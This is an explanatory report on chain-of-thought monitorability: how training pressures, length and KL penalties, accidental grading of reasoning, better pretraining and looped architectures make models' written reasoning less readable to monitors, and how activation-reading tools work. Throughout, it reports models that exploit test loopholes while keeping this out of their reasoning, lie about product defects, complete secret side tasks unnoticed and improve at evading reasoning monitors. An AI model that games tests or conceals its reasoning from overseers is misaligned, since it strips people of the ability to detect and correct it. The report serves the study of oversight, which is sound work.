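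How much a model relies on gibberish in its reasoning could change as training continues. One reader of the project's report predicted that models first produce gibberish they ignore, then use it where ordinary words would work as well, and finally come to depend on it. That would explain why different experiments find gibberish that is unused, replaceable or necessary. No experiment described here has followed one model through all three stages, but a developer could run the fine-tuning test on checkpoints saved during training.

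## Rewards and penalties that reach the written reasoning

Outcome-based RL does not grade the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that earlier chatbots' step-by-step working, by contrast, had to be as helpful and harmless as the rest of the answer.

OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising bad thoughts can remove them from a model's chain of thought without removing the bad behaviour. In its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises developers not to train the chain of thought except to improve outputs and actions. It also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' reasoning, because this might pressure them to tidy it up for readers.

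Training often puts pressure on the reasoning anyway, and a developer may not notice.

### Graders and length penalties

The most direct pressure on written reasoning comes from rewards that depend on it, such as the language reward DeepSeek used for R1. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes stronger cases among open models. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek gave the reward model for helpfulness only the answers, but gave the one for harmlessness the reasoning as well. The Chinese company MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model that turned out to favour length. M1 exploited this by writing more, and MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model during the run. Many other developers don't say what their graders were given.

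A length penalty changes the reasoning without anyone judging its content. Developers use one because long reasoning is expensive. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what it does to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. The model answered each science question eight times. If all eight answers were correct, any response longer than the median received

reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

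and the others received 1. With a median of 1,000 tokens and a longest response of 3,000, a response of 2,000 tokens gets 0.5. The model therefore gains by leaving out any step it can manage without, even if a reader needs it.

Another language model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. The researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so perfectly legible text with a coverage of 1 scores only 2. After 200 training steps, the average combined score fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 77.9% to 58.8%, which seems too large a drop to fit the paper's description of the effect on performance as slight. The penalty seems to have removed steps that the model needed as well as steps that only a reader needed.

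### Pressure that arrives through the answer

A grader that sees only the answer can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Suppose one weight makes the phrase "I'm not sure" more likely wherever the model writes. If a reward model gives lower scores to answers containing the phrase, the update lowers that weight, and the phrase becomes rarer in the reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues warned of this and of a slower version, in which a company shows chains of thought to the people who rate answers, and their preferences about reasoning can end up in a reward model that is never given any reasoning.

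Anthropic reports that messages to users from Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, occasionally include passages that resemble the model's private reasoning. Training shapes the style of those messages, and the company thinks this could also make the private reasoning more user-friendly and less likely to mention secrets.

Developers also put pressure on the written reasoning when they use it to choose between training set-ups. Suppose a company tries ten set-ups and keeps the one whose chains of thought mention cheating least. That model may cheat less than the others, or it may just mention its cheating less often. The choice rewards reasoning that doesn't mention cheating, even though none of the ten training runs rewarded the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe this as evolutionary pressure, and it can build up even if a company reads the reasoning only to find and fix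 loopholes in its tasks.

Anthropic tries to limit this pressure by not consulting a monitor while fixing a problem found with it. Instead, the company builds a simple test that recreates the problem and develops a fix against that test, using training data that resembles neither the test nor the original problem. This reduces the pressure but can't remove it, because the monitors' results still influence the next round of training.

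### A KL penalty on reasoning

A KL penalty helps to keep a model's reasoning in ordinary language, but it also acts as a small reward for reasoning like the reference model. For each token, the reward is

−β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.02, a token that the policy gives a probability of 0.5 and the reference model 0.05 costs 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.046. If the policy has learned to do something that the reference model would rarely have described, describing it costs more than writing something conventional.

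A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a small experiment on this in June 2026. The researchers trained Olmo 3 and a Qwen model, each with 32 billion weights, on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them at the start. In the instructions, the researchers told the models about loopholes in the tests and asked them not to use these loopholes, but the models learned to use them anyway.

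In three repeats with Olmo 3, when training included a KL penalty, the model's reasoning was consistently less likely to match what its code did. Qwen's reasoning often failed to match even without the penalty, and almost always failed with it. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss.

The researchers think the loopholes were easy enough to use without reasoning about them, so the outcome-based reward gave the model no reason to mention them, while the KL penalty favoured reasoning that resembled the original model's. Applying the penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch. Some mismatch remained, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

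The experiment used only three simple loopholes, which were the same in every problem, and a language model judged whether the reasoning described them. It is not publicly known whether the leading companies use KL penalties in their own RL. Dropping the penalty may also have a drawback, since the models whose reasoning openly described the cheating behaved worse on other tests of misbehaviour. Still, the result shows why legibility is a poor substitute for monitorability, because a penalty may keep the text looking normal by suppressing unusual content, such as descriptions of cheating.

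### Anthropic's repeated errors

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of the RL episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score the quality of responses. The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the company gave no percentage for them.

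Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase didn't reduce the model's accuracy on mathematics, so the exact wording didn't contain hidden information that was useful to the model, at least on those problems. However, when the model wrote long reasoning, it completed a secret side task without a monitor noticing about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Neither result isolates the effect of the error, because that would require a second Mythos Preview trained without it.

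Such an error could also affect later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned by supervised fine-tuning from the reasoning of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes three such incidents. In the first, graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. A separate bug then exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have overhauled its process after finding that bug, which might have prevented the third incident, the much larger exposure in Mythos Preview.

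The larger error should have been easy to catch by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received, a check Redwood Research suggests. The error affected 8% of episodes, so a reader who knew to look for exposed reasoning would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92^100) of missing it. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A test that works at scale is to change only the reasoning in a finished attempt and see whether the reward changes. Redwood guessed that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it had no inside knowledge of how the mistakes happened.

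Redwood Research's criticism mainly concerns the effect of such mistakes on more dangerous models. If a company can't tell which signals reached its training, it can't know which of its safety tests are still independent. Redwood acknowledged that Anthropic's case for the safety of its current models relies little on readable reasoning, and that the company probably takes more care with the parts it does rely on. Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed to the essay, also doubted that the accidents were the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He suspected that the main reason was the blurred line between reasoning and answers.

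### OpenAI's scan of past runs

The same essay praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had scanned earlier runs with an automated system it built to detect training on chains of thought, and found that some graders (language models whose scores fed into the reward) had seen the reasoning along with the answer.

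Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses findings that OpenAI shared with Redwood in draft. The models whose written reasoning was accidentally graded included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader involved scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

OpenAI saw no clear sign of damage. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as the latter agreed with slightly reworded versions of themselves, so seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the rewards. The models' monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. This score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which treats monitorability as depending on both how much a model's text reveals and how well a monitor can use it. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and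 found the score unaffected, but didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also deliberately graded the reasoning in separate experiments. All but one affected more samples than the training of any released model had, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially.

Redwood Research mostly accepted this. Its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the disclosure had caused him. He was still concerned that there might be an effect too small for these tests to detect. Differently worded graders might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning had changed 1% of the scores. He guessed that the whole run might have involved 10 trillion tokens. If so, up to 1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion, or 1.5 billion tokens, could have received a distorted reward. That may be more RL than almost any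 published study of how quickly monitorability degrades has used.

A small distortion could matter if it affected something rare. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million attempts. The model might have stopped mentioning such a wish without any change in its monitorability score, which reflects much more common behaviour. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence. Even if it had, he expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts to do actual damage, so the main loss would be early evidence about the model's aims.

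OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but it kept the amount of RL secret and didn't share the evidence for some claims. Redwood Research concluded that the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively. It also warned against focusing too much on accidental grading, because SFT on earlier models' outputs and pressure on answers that carries over to the reasoning could plausibly have larger effects, and scanning for exposed reasoning would detect neither.

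### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

If some pressure on the reasoning is hard to avoid, a developer could try to add pressure in a helpful direction. Anwar and colleagues propose a short extra stage of training that rewards mutual information between the reasoning and the output. This is a measure of how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the question already reveals. The model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt earns

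reward = (1 / length of output) × [log P(output | question, own reasoning) − log(average of P(output | question, reasoning k) over all attempts k)]

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one ends in a one-token answer that had a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning. The same answer would have had probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the reasoning from the other three attempts. The four probabilities average 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains of thought had made the answer equally likely, the reward would be 0. So flawless working on the pens problem would get almost no reward if every attempt led to 79.

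The reward requires neither labels for good and bad behaviour nor a monitor. But it measures only whether the reasoning predicts the output. A model that wrote "I'll cheat" before every honest solution and "I'll do this properly" before every dishonest one would score as well as a truthful model. To discourage the model from inventing such a private code, the researchers limit how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought can move from those of the starting model, using a measure called chi-squared divergence. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the attempts, so that training concentrates on the rest.

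Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a chain of thought must carry information about the output to be useful to a monitor, but that this is not sufficient. Some of that information is about the property the monitor checks for, such as whether code cheats, and the rest is about other features of the output. Training can increase the total without adding any information about that property.

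*Monitorability Is Trainable* tested the method on three models with damaged reasoning, including the GPT-OSS-120B model that had learned to write less. For that model, the extra stage recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions, 42% on a general knowledge test and 24% on competition mathematics, while keeping most of the reduction in length. The paper's claim to recover "most or all" of the loss is therefore too strong for general knowledge and mathematics. The science result is also uncertain, because a separate table gives the treated model an average of 3.465 under the same settings, slightly below the 3.480 reported before treatment. The two figures perhaps come from different rounds of grading.

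The second was a 7-billion-weight coding model that usually cheated on its tests and concealed this in its reasoning. The third, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-support agent. It had learned from synthetic documents, without RL, to deny known product defects and keep this out of its reasoning. The table shows both models before and after the extra stage.

| Measure | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Support model, before | Support model, after |
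|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated, or denied a known defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Of these, flagged by a monitor | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Other attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

The support model's remaining lies became easy to spot, but the monitor still missed most of the coding model's cheating. Without the limit on changing outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the coding model's cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of other attempts, and the model properly solved only 20.7% of the problems, compared with 48.6% with the limit.

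The method also changed what the models did, although it never rewarded honest behaviour. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues had the untreated coding model write code from the treated model's reasoning. It solved 47.6% of the problems this way, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. The extra stage had mostly taught the treated model to write different reasoning, which the untreated model could already turn into correct code.

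This reward itself puts pressure on the reasoning, which the Frontier Model Forum advises against. In the extreme case, a model could earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning, though Anwar and colleagues did not see this happen when they first used the reward during RL. A model could also learn to control what its reasoning reveals. Training doesn't include a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool, but Anwar and colleagues accept that their objective can't guarantee the model won't learn this control. They tested how often the model trained with a length penalty could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning. They found no clear increase after the extra stage. Adjusted for length, the rate was 6.1% before it and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on the settings. The length penalty had already raised the rate from 3.2%.

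The reward had one visible side effect, which was longer reasoning. When the researchers trained a smaller model on ethical judgements, its reasoning grew from about 33 sentences to 109 within 100 steps, and they chose an earlier checkpoint for their main results. They haven't tested whether the improvements survive further RL. A company that used this method midway through a long run would need to know this, because the pressures that damaged the reasoning would resume when the extra stage ended.

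## How much of the loss of readable reasoning in frontier models comes from reinforcement learning

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought revealed less to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine months earlier, the company had tracked two of its largest RL runs and found little loss of monitorability. The drop in Astra could also have causes other than RL, because OpenAI had markedly improved its pretraining before Astra, and the model reportedly has a new architecture that lets it do more computation before it writes each token.

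### How OpenAI scores monitorability

The earlier result comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025. In each of its tests, one model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads what the first one wrote and predicts some property of the first model's behaviour. The text only has to let the monitor predict correctly, even if it isn't a faithful record of what happened inside the network.

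To score a monitor, the researchers needed to know the right answer themselves, which is hard for a question like "Did this hint influence the model?" They used three kinds of test to get around this:

- An intervention test changes something in the prompt. For example, the researchers added a patient's own guess to a medical case. If the model then gives that diagnosis more often, the guess must have influenced some of its answers, and the monitor should find signs of this.
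- A process test uses problems with only a few known solutions. Experts listed the valid ways to work out the speed of a certain muon (a subatomic particle), each of which relies on a named principle of physics. A model that gets the right speed almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor looks for it in the text.
- An outcome-property test uses a property that anyone can check from the result. In one, the model gets a coding task that no honest program can complete. If the program passes, the model cheated.

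The basic score is the true positive rate (the share of real cases caught) times the true negative rate (the share of other cases cleared). Xiong and colleagues later used this product, called g-mean². A monitor that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The product is useful for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of cheating and clears 99% of honest attempts. The product of these two rates is 0.98 however often the model cheats. F1, a common score that combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.99 if half the attempts are cheating but only about 0.66 if 1% are, so a better-behaved model would look harder to monitor.

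Intervention tests need an adjustment, because some answers would have been the same without the hint. Take a question with four options and a hint that the answer is D. Suppose the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint added 60 points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers. The researchers ask the monitor to flag only that minimum share. If it flags 60% of the D answers, its adjusted true positive rate is 0.60/0.706 = 0.85. The full score is

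g-mean² = adjusted true positive rate × √(true negative rate with the hint × true negative rate without it)

If the monitor correctly clears 81% of the other answers when the model saw the hint and 100% of the answers when the model didn't, the score is 0.85 × √(0.81 × 1) = 0.765.

A model can apply the right theorem and still make an arithmetic error, so process tests have no clear negatives and are scored only on the true positive rate.

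### Two frontier runs

The researchers applied these tests to checkpoints from the RL runs of early versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both runs, average monitorability rose at the start and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. The early rise matches what Xiong and colleagues saw in small open models.

Comparing checkpoints from the same run gives the best available evidence of how much RL contributes to the loss of readable reasoning. The checkpoints share the same pretraining and architecture, so neither can explain a difference between them. The researchers stress that this evidence comes from only two runs.

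The averages don't show that monitorability fell on three of the simpler tests during o3's training. Two of these tests put hints into multiple-choice questions, and the researchers think the scores fell because o3 had learned to write less on those questions. On the third, o3 had almost stopped responding to the intervention, so the score was mostly noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter for such cases to the released version of the tests. Across both runs, monitorability broadly rose and fell with the amount of reasoning the model wrote.

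To check whether the tests could detect serious damage, the researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, with a reward for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, at first mainly because it wrote far less. The score kept falling after the length had settled, and some of the model's reasoning shrank to filler such as the word "Weasel". A second model, penalised only for mentioning three topics, got worse on just one of 13 evaluations. So an average score that stays level during RL is good evidence against general damage, but weaker evidence that the model hasn't stopped mentioning a few specific things.

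The study also found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can often match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. A company that uses short reasoning to save money therefore loses monitorability regardless of the effects of its RL training.

### Astra writes less

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats these tests on Astra. When the models had no instruction or incentive to hide anything, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than Sol's at most reasoning lengths. The gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer.

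With both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought and more often leaving them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap disappeared.

A different problem remained in how Astra explained its answers and code. In the test that included a patient's guess, the guess changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical case for the guessed diagnosis. Longer reasoning didn't fix this. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary modular code, while Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI thinks this isn't necessarily deliberate, but it considers Astra's wording less legible.

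The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra and found its reasoning more compressed than Sol's and more likely to contain phrases with no clear meaning, though testers could still generally understand it. Neither set of results suggests that Astra reasons in a private language instead of English.

Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions and final answers alone, partly because it more often disclosed in its answers that it had used a hint. But a monitor that could also read the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths.

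The monitor in these comparisons was GPT-5.6 Sol. *Monitoring Monitorability* had already warned that a monitor might find it easier to read models that write as it does, so some of the gap could come from Sol having an advantage in reading its own reasoning. Using a monitor from another company would make the comparison fairer.

### Control over the reasoning

OpenAI also tracks CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. A model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either, so a low score is reassuring.

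OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* covers 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters" or "avoid this keyword". As of March 2026, no frontier model followed these instructions in its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. The models controlled their final answers much better, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3% according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it noted that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

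RL seemed to reduce controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning. OpenAI tracked OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an Ai2 model with 7 billion weights, and found that its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during RL. One likely reason is that a reward for correct answers gives a model no credit for following such instructions.

Length also matters a great deal. If a model has a 99.9% chance of obeying the instruction at each token, it will obey throughout 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time, but throughout 4,000 tokens only about 2% of the time. A model whose reasoning grows longer during RL will therefore become less controllable even if its skill stays the same. For this reason, OpenAI compares models at matched lengths, and the first row of the table below uses only chains of thought with 750 to 1,250 tokens.

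| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's tests at matched length | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, AISI's tests | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of mathematics solved without written reasoning, AISI | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Within six months, the reassuring result from March no longer held. Astra could write a whole solution in alternating upper and lower case. When told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

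OpenAI found that Astra's controllability increased during RL, whereas that of earlier models had decreased. The company is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, a mistake it had found in some earlier training runs.

RL lowered controllability in one model and raised it in another, possibly because the two runs had little in common. The Ai2 model trained only on mathematics, while a commercial model also has to learn to follow its users' instructions. A habit of obeying instructions in the answer could easily carry over to the reasoning, as other pressures on answers can. In its study of 10 November 2026, OpenAI attributes the higher controllability to RL and to training text written by other models, which is consistent with the carry-over explanation but doesn't prove it.

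The desk example suggests another contributor. Astra could fill its reasoning with scenery because it didn't need the space to find the answer. A model that can find the answer without written reasoning can use that space to write whatever the instruction asks for. OpenAI reports that controllability rose along with what Astra can do without written reasoning.

More control over its reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found, across 12 models, that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the kind of monitoring test. In some of the tests in OpenAI's November study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. The scores under ordinary conditions are better evidence of how Astra behaves than its 60.9%, which is a warning about what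 it could do.

### Solving problems without writing anything

The last row of the table shows no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning. AISI expresses it as a time horizon, roughly the time a skilled person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's horizon on competition mathematics was between eight and nine times as long as Sol's. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

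Korbak and colleagues' working-memory argument is that a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. This still holds for Astra, but the series has to be longer than it did for Sol. On a problem that takes a person 15 minutes, Sol would usually have had to write something down. Astra often doesn't have to, so a monitor may find no reasoning to read.

Where does the ability come from? The leading candidate is pretraining. In pretraining, the training program minimises

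loss = −average of log P(actual next token)

and perplexity, a common way to report the result, is e^loss. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8 every time, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8. If it gives a probability of 1/4, they are 1.39 and 4.

A network with lower loss might also be able to work out more without writing down its steps. To predict the number after an equals sign, for example, it has to do the calculation within its layers. A network that predicts text better is probably better at many such calculations.

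In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collected evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more without a chain of thought once training is finished. OpenAI similarly attributed this ability to lower pretraining loss and some architectural changes in its November study. But this evidence comes mostly from comparing successive models, which differ in many other ways.

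OpenAI's history offers a rough check. Its pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* by the blogger thezvi. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Reasoning mostly stayed readable during those years, while RL was growing and pretraining loss barely changed. Monitorability held up in the o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max runs, and GPT-5.2 Thinking could control only 0.2% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters. Readability declined later, after pretraining had started to improve. This timing counts against RL as the sole cause, but the evidence is imperfect because GPT-5.4 Thinking still scored only 0.3% on the same measure, and OpenAI's RL methods and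 data were presumably changing too.

### Recurrent depth

The other possible cause is architecture. In models with recurrent depth, also called looped transformers, the activations go through some layers several times instead of once before the model writes the next token.

Suppose a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 40 four times. Each token then gets 20 + 4 × 40 = 180 layers of computation, with no additional weights. Results from later layers in the loop can also return to earlier ones without being written as text, so the model has less need to reason in text.

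The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported shortly before Astra's release that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would make it reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that the technique lets the model think for longer before each token of its reasoning, and suggests that this may make the reasoning less transparent. According to that article, three safety researchers had been raising this concern inside OpenAI before the company dismissed them. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

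In Astra's system card, OpenAI says only that it is quite confident the changes in controllability are "not differentially due to any architectural changes". *astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the release, applies this statement both to Astra's greater control over its reasoning and to its greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning (no-CoT capability). But the statement doesn't rule out an architectural effect on no-CoT capability, and in November OpenAI listed architecture among the causes of that capability.

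So both sides of the dispute could be largely right. Recurrent depth may have little direct effect on whether Astra can write in alternating capitals, but a large effect on how often it needs to write out its reasoning at all. The second effect matters more for ordinary monitoring, because Astra's lower scores come mostly from short and empty chains of thought. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large that effect is.

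Three days after the system card came out, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* that the company was becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, and gave three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of pressure. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. He doesn't mention recurrent depth. He also doesn't blame outcome-based reward, which in his view gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything when it writes its chain of thought.

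### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November 2026. When OpenAI tested whether its models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, GPT-6 Astra was better at it than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better still in some tests, according to the system card as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This measures ability under pressure and is only weak evidence about ordinary use.

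The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes every score from ordinary conditions harder to interpret, because a model may reason differently when it recognises a test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning already showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. However, OpenAI found this by reading the chains of thought, so they still reveal things that a developer would want to know.

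### Ability and habit

OpenAI summarizes Astra's results under ordinary conditions by saying that the model has less "propensity and necessity" to put its reasoning into words. The two probably have different causes. Pretraining and recurrent depth reduce the necessity, because the network can do more computation before each token. RL shapes the propensity, which is the model's tendency to write its reasoning out whether or not it needs to.

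Better pretraining and RL can combine to reduce readable reasoning. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it writes out its reasoning and 50% when it doesn't. Outcome-based RL will strongly reinforce writing out the reasoning. Now suppose better pretraining lets the model get 90% right either way. The reward for correct answers no longer favours written reasoning, and even a slight penalty on length will teach the model to stop producing it. RL causes the change in behaviour, but it would not have done so without the improvement in pretraining.

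So no single percentage describes how much of the loss comes from RL. RL by itself seems to have done little harm to monitorability while the underlying models stayed much the same. Its role is clearer in Astra's controllability, which rose during RL. Most likely, pretraining and perhaps architecture made short and empty chains of thought possible, and RL or some other later stage of training made them common. The claim that later training made them common is an inference, since OpenAI hasn't published how Astra's monitorability under ordinary conditions changed over its RL run.

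Publishing that curve would be the easiest way to learn more. It should show monitorability both at a fixed reasoning effort and at matched lengths. If monitorability falls only at fixed effort, RL is teaching the model to write less, and if it also falls at matched lengths, RL is making what the model writes less informative as well.

To isolate the effect of recurrent depth, a developer would need to pretrain two models on the same data, one with the loop and one without, and give both the same RL. Testing each model before and after RL gives four measurements. Suppose RL lowers monitorability by 0.02 in the ordinary model and by 0.12 in the looped one. Then the harm comes mainly from combining the loop with RL, and a study of either alone would miss it.

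Even this design requires choosing what to hold equal. If both models get the same amount of computing power, the looped one may reach a lower pretraining loss, and the comparison will then mix the effects of architecture and capability. If the developer instead stops training each model at the same loss, any remaining difference comes from the loop. Both comparisons are worth running, because a company that adopts recurrent depth gets the combined effect whether or not the loop is directly responsible.

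Researchers outside the companies can run smaller versions of this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) applies intervention tests much like OpenAI's to looped models. Its score is only the adjusted true positive rate, which false alarms don't lower, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. A fair comparison with ordinary models would also need the true negative rate.

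Training data may be the hardest explanation to test. *astra is hard to monitor* raises the possibility that pretraining text now contains many examples of AI companies monitoring chains of thought, from which a model could learn that someone reads its reasoning. Text generated by older models could also pass on their habits. To measure either effect, a developer would have to pretrain the model again without the suspect text and keep everything else the same. That is too expensive with a model like Astra. It is feasible with a small model, but a small model might not learn the same lesson from the text.

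## Reading activations while the model keeps changing

A model that solves a problem without writing anything down still computes activations at every layer, so researchers can look there for reasoning that the text leaves out. The tools they use share a weakness, which is that each is fitted to the activations of one checkpoint, and further RL changes the network that produces those activations.

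### Linear probes

The simplest tool is the linear probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built probes for harmful requests in roughly this way:

1. Run 450 prompts through the model, each labelled safe or unsafe, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Fit one weight per activation, so that unsafe prompts get high scores and safe prompts get low ones.
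3. Score every new prompt with

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of fitted weights and b is an offset. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. With x = (2, 1), w = (0.5, −0.2) and b = −0.3, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the probe flags the prompt. In a real model, x has several thousand entries. The score depends only on the part of x that lies along w, so changes in any perpendicular direction do not affect it.

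### Sparse autoencoders

A probe is useful only to someone who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of features. It works like a crosscoder for a single model, with one encoder and one decoder. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

loss = ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × sum of feature strengths

where h is the model's activations and λ sets how strongly training favours short lists of features. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

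Suppose a dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (3, 4). The decoder can rebuild them exactly as 3 of A plus 4 of B, for a total strength of 7, or as 5 of C, for a total of 5. The penalty on total strength is lower for C, so training favours C even if A and B occurred together, when it should do so only if C stands for one concept.

### Models that describe activations

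Probes and SAEs can report only what is on a fixed list. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's activations in words. In LatentQA, introduced by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, the researchers start from text with a known property, such as an instruction to play a certain character. They feed the resulting activations to a second model, ask it a question about them, and train it to minimise

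loss = −log P(known answer | question, activations)

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation oracles, introduced in 2025, as models trained with LatentQA to accept arbitrary questions about a model's activations. But researchers can train them only on questions whose answers the researchers can find out.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need known answers. Anthropic's researchers introduced them in May 2026, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give this procedure:

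1. Take the activations h from one layer of the target model.
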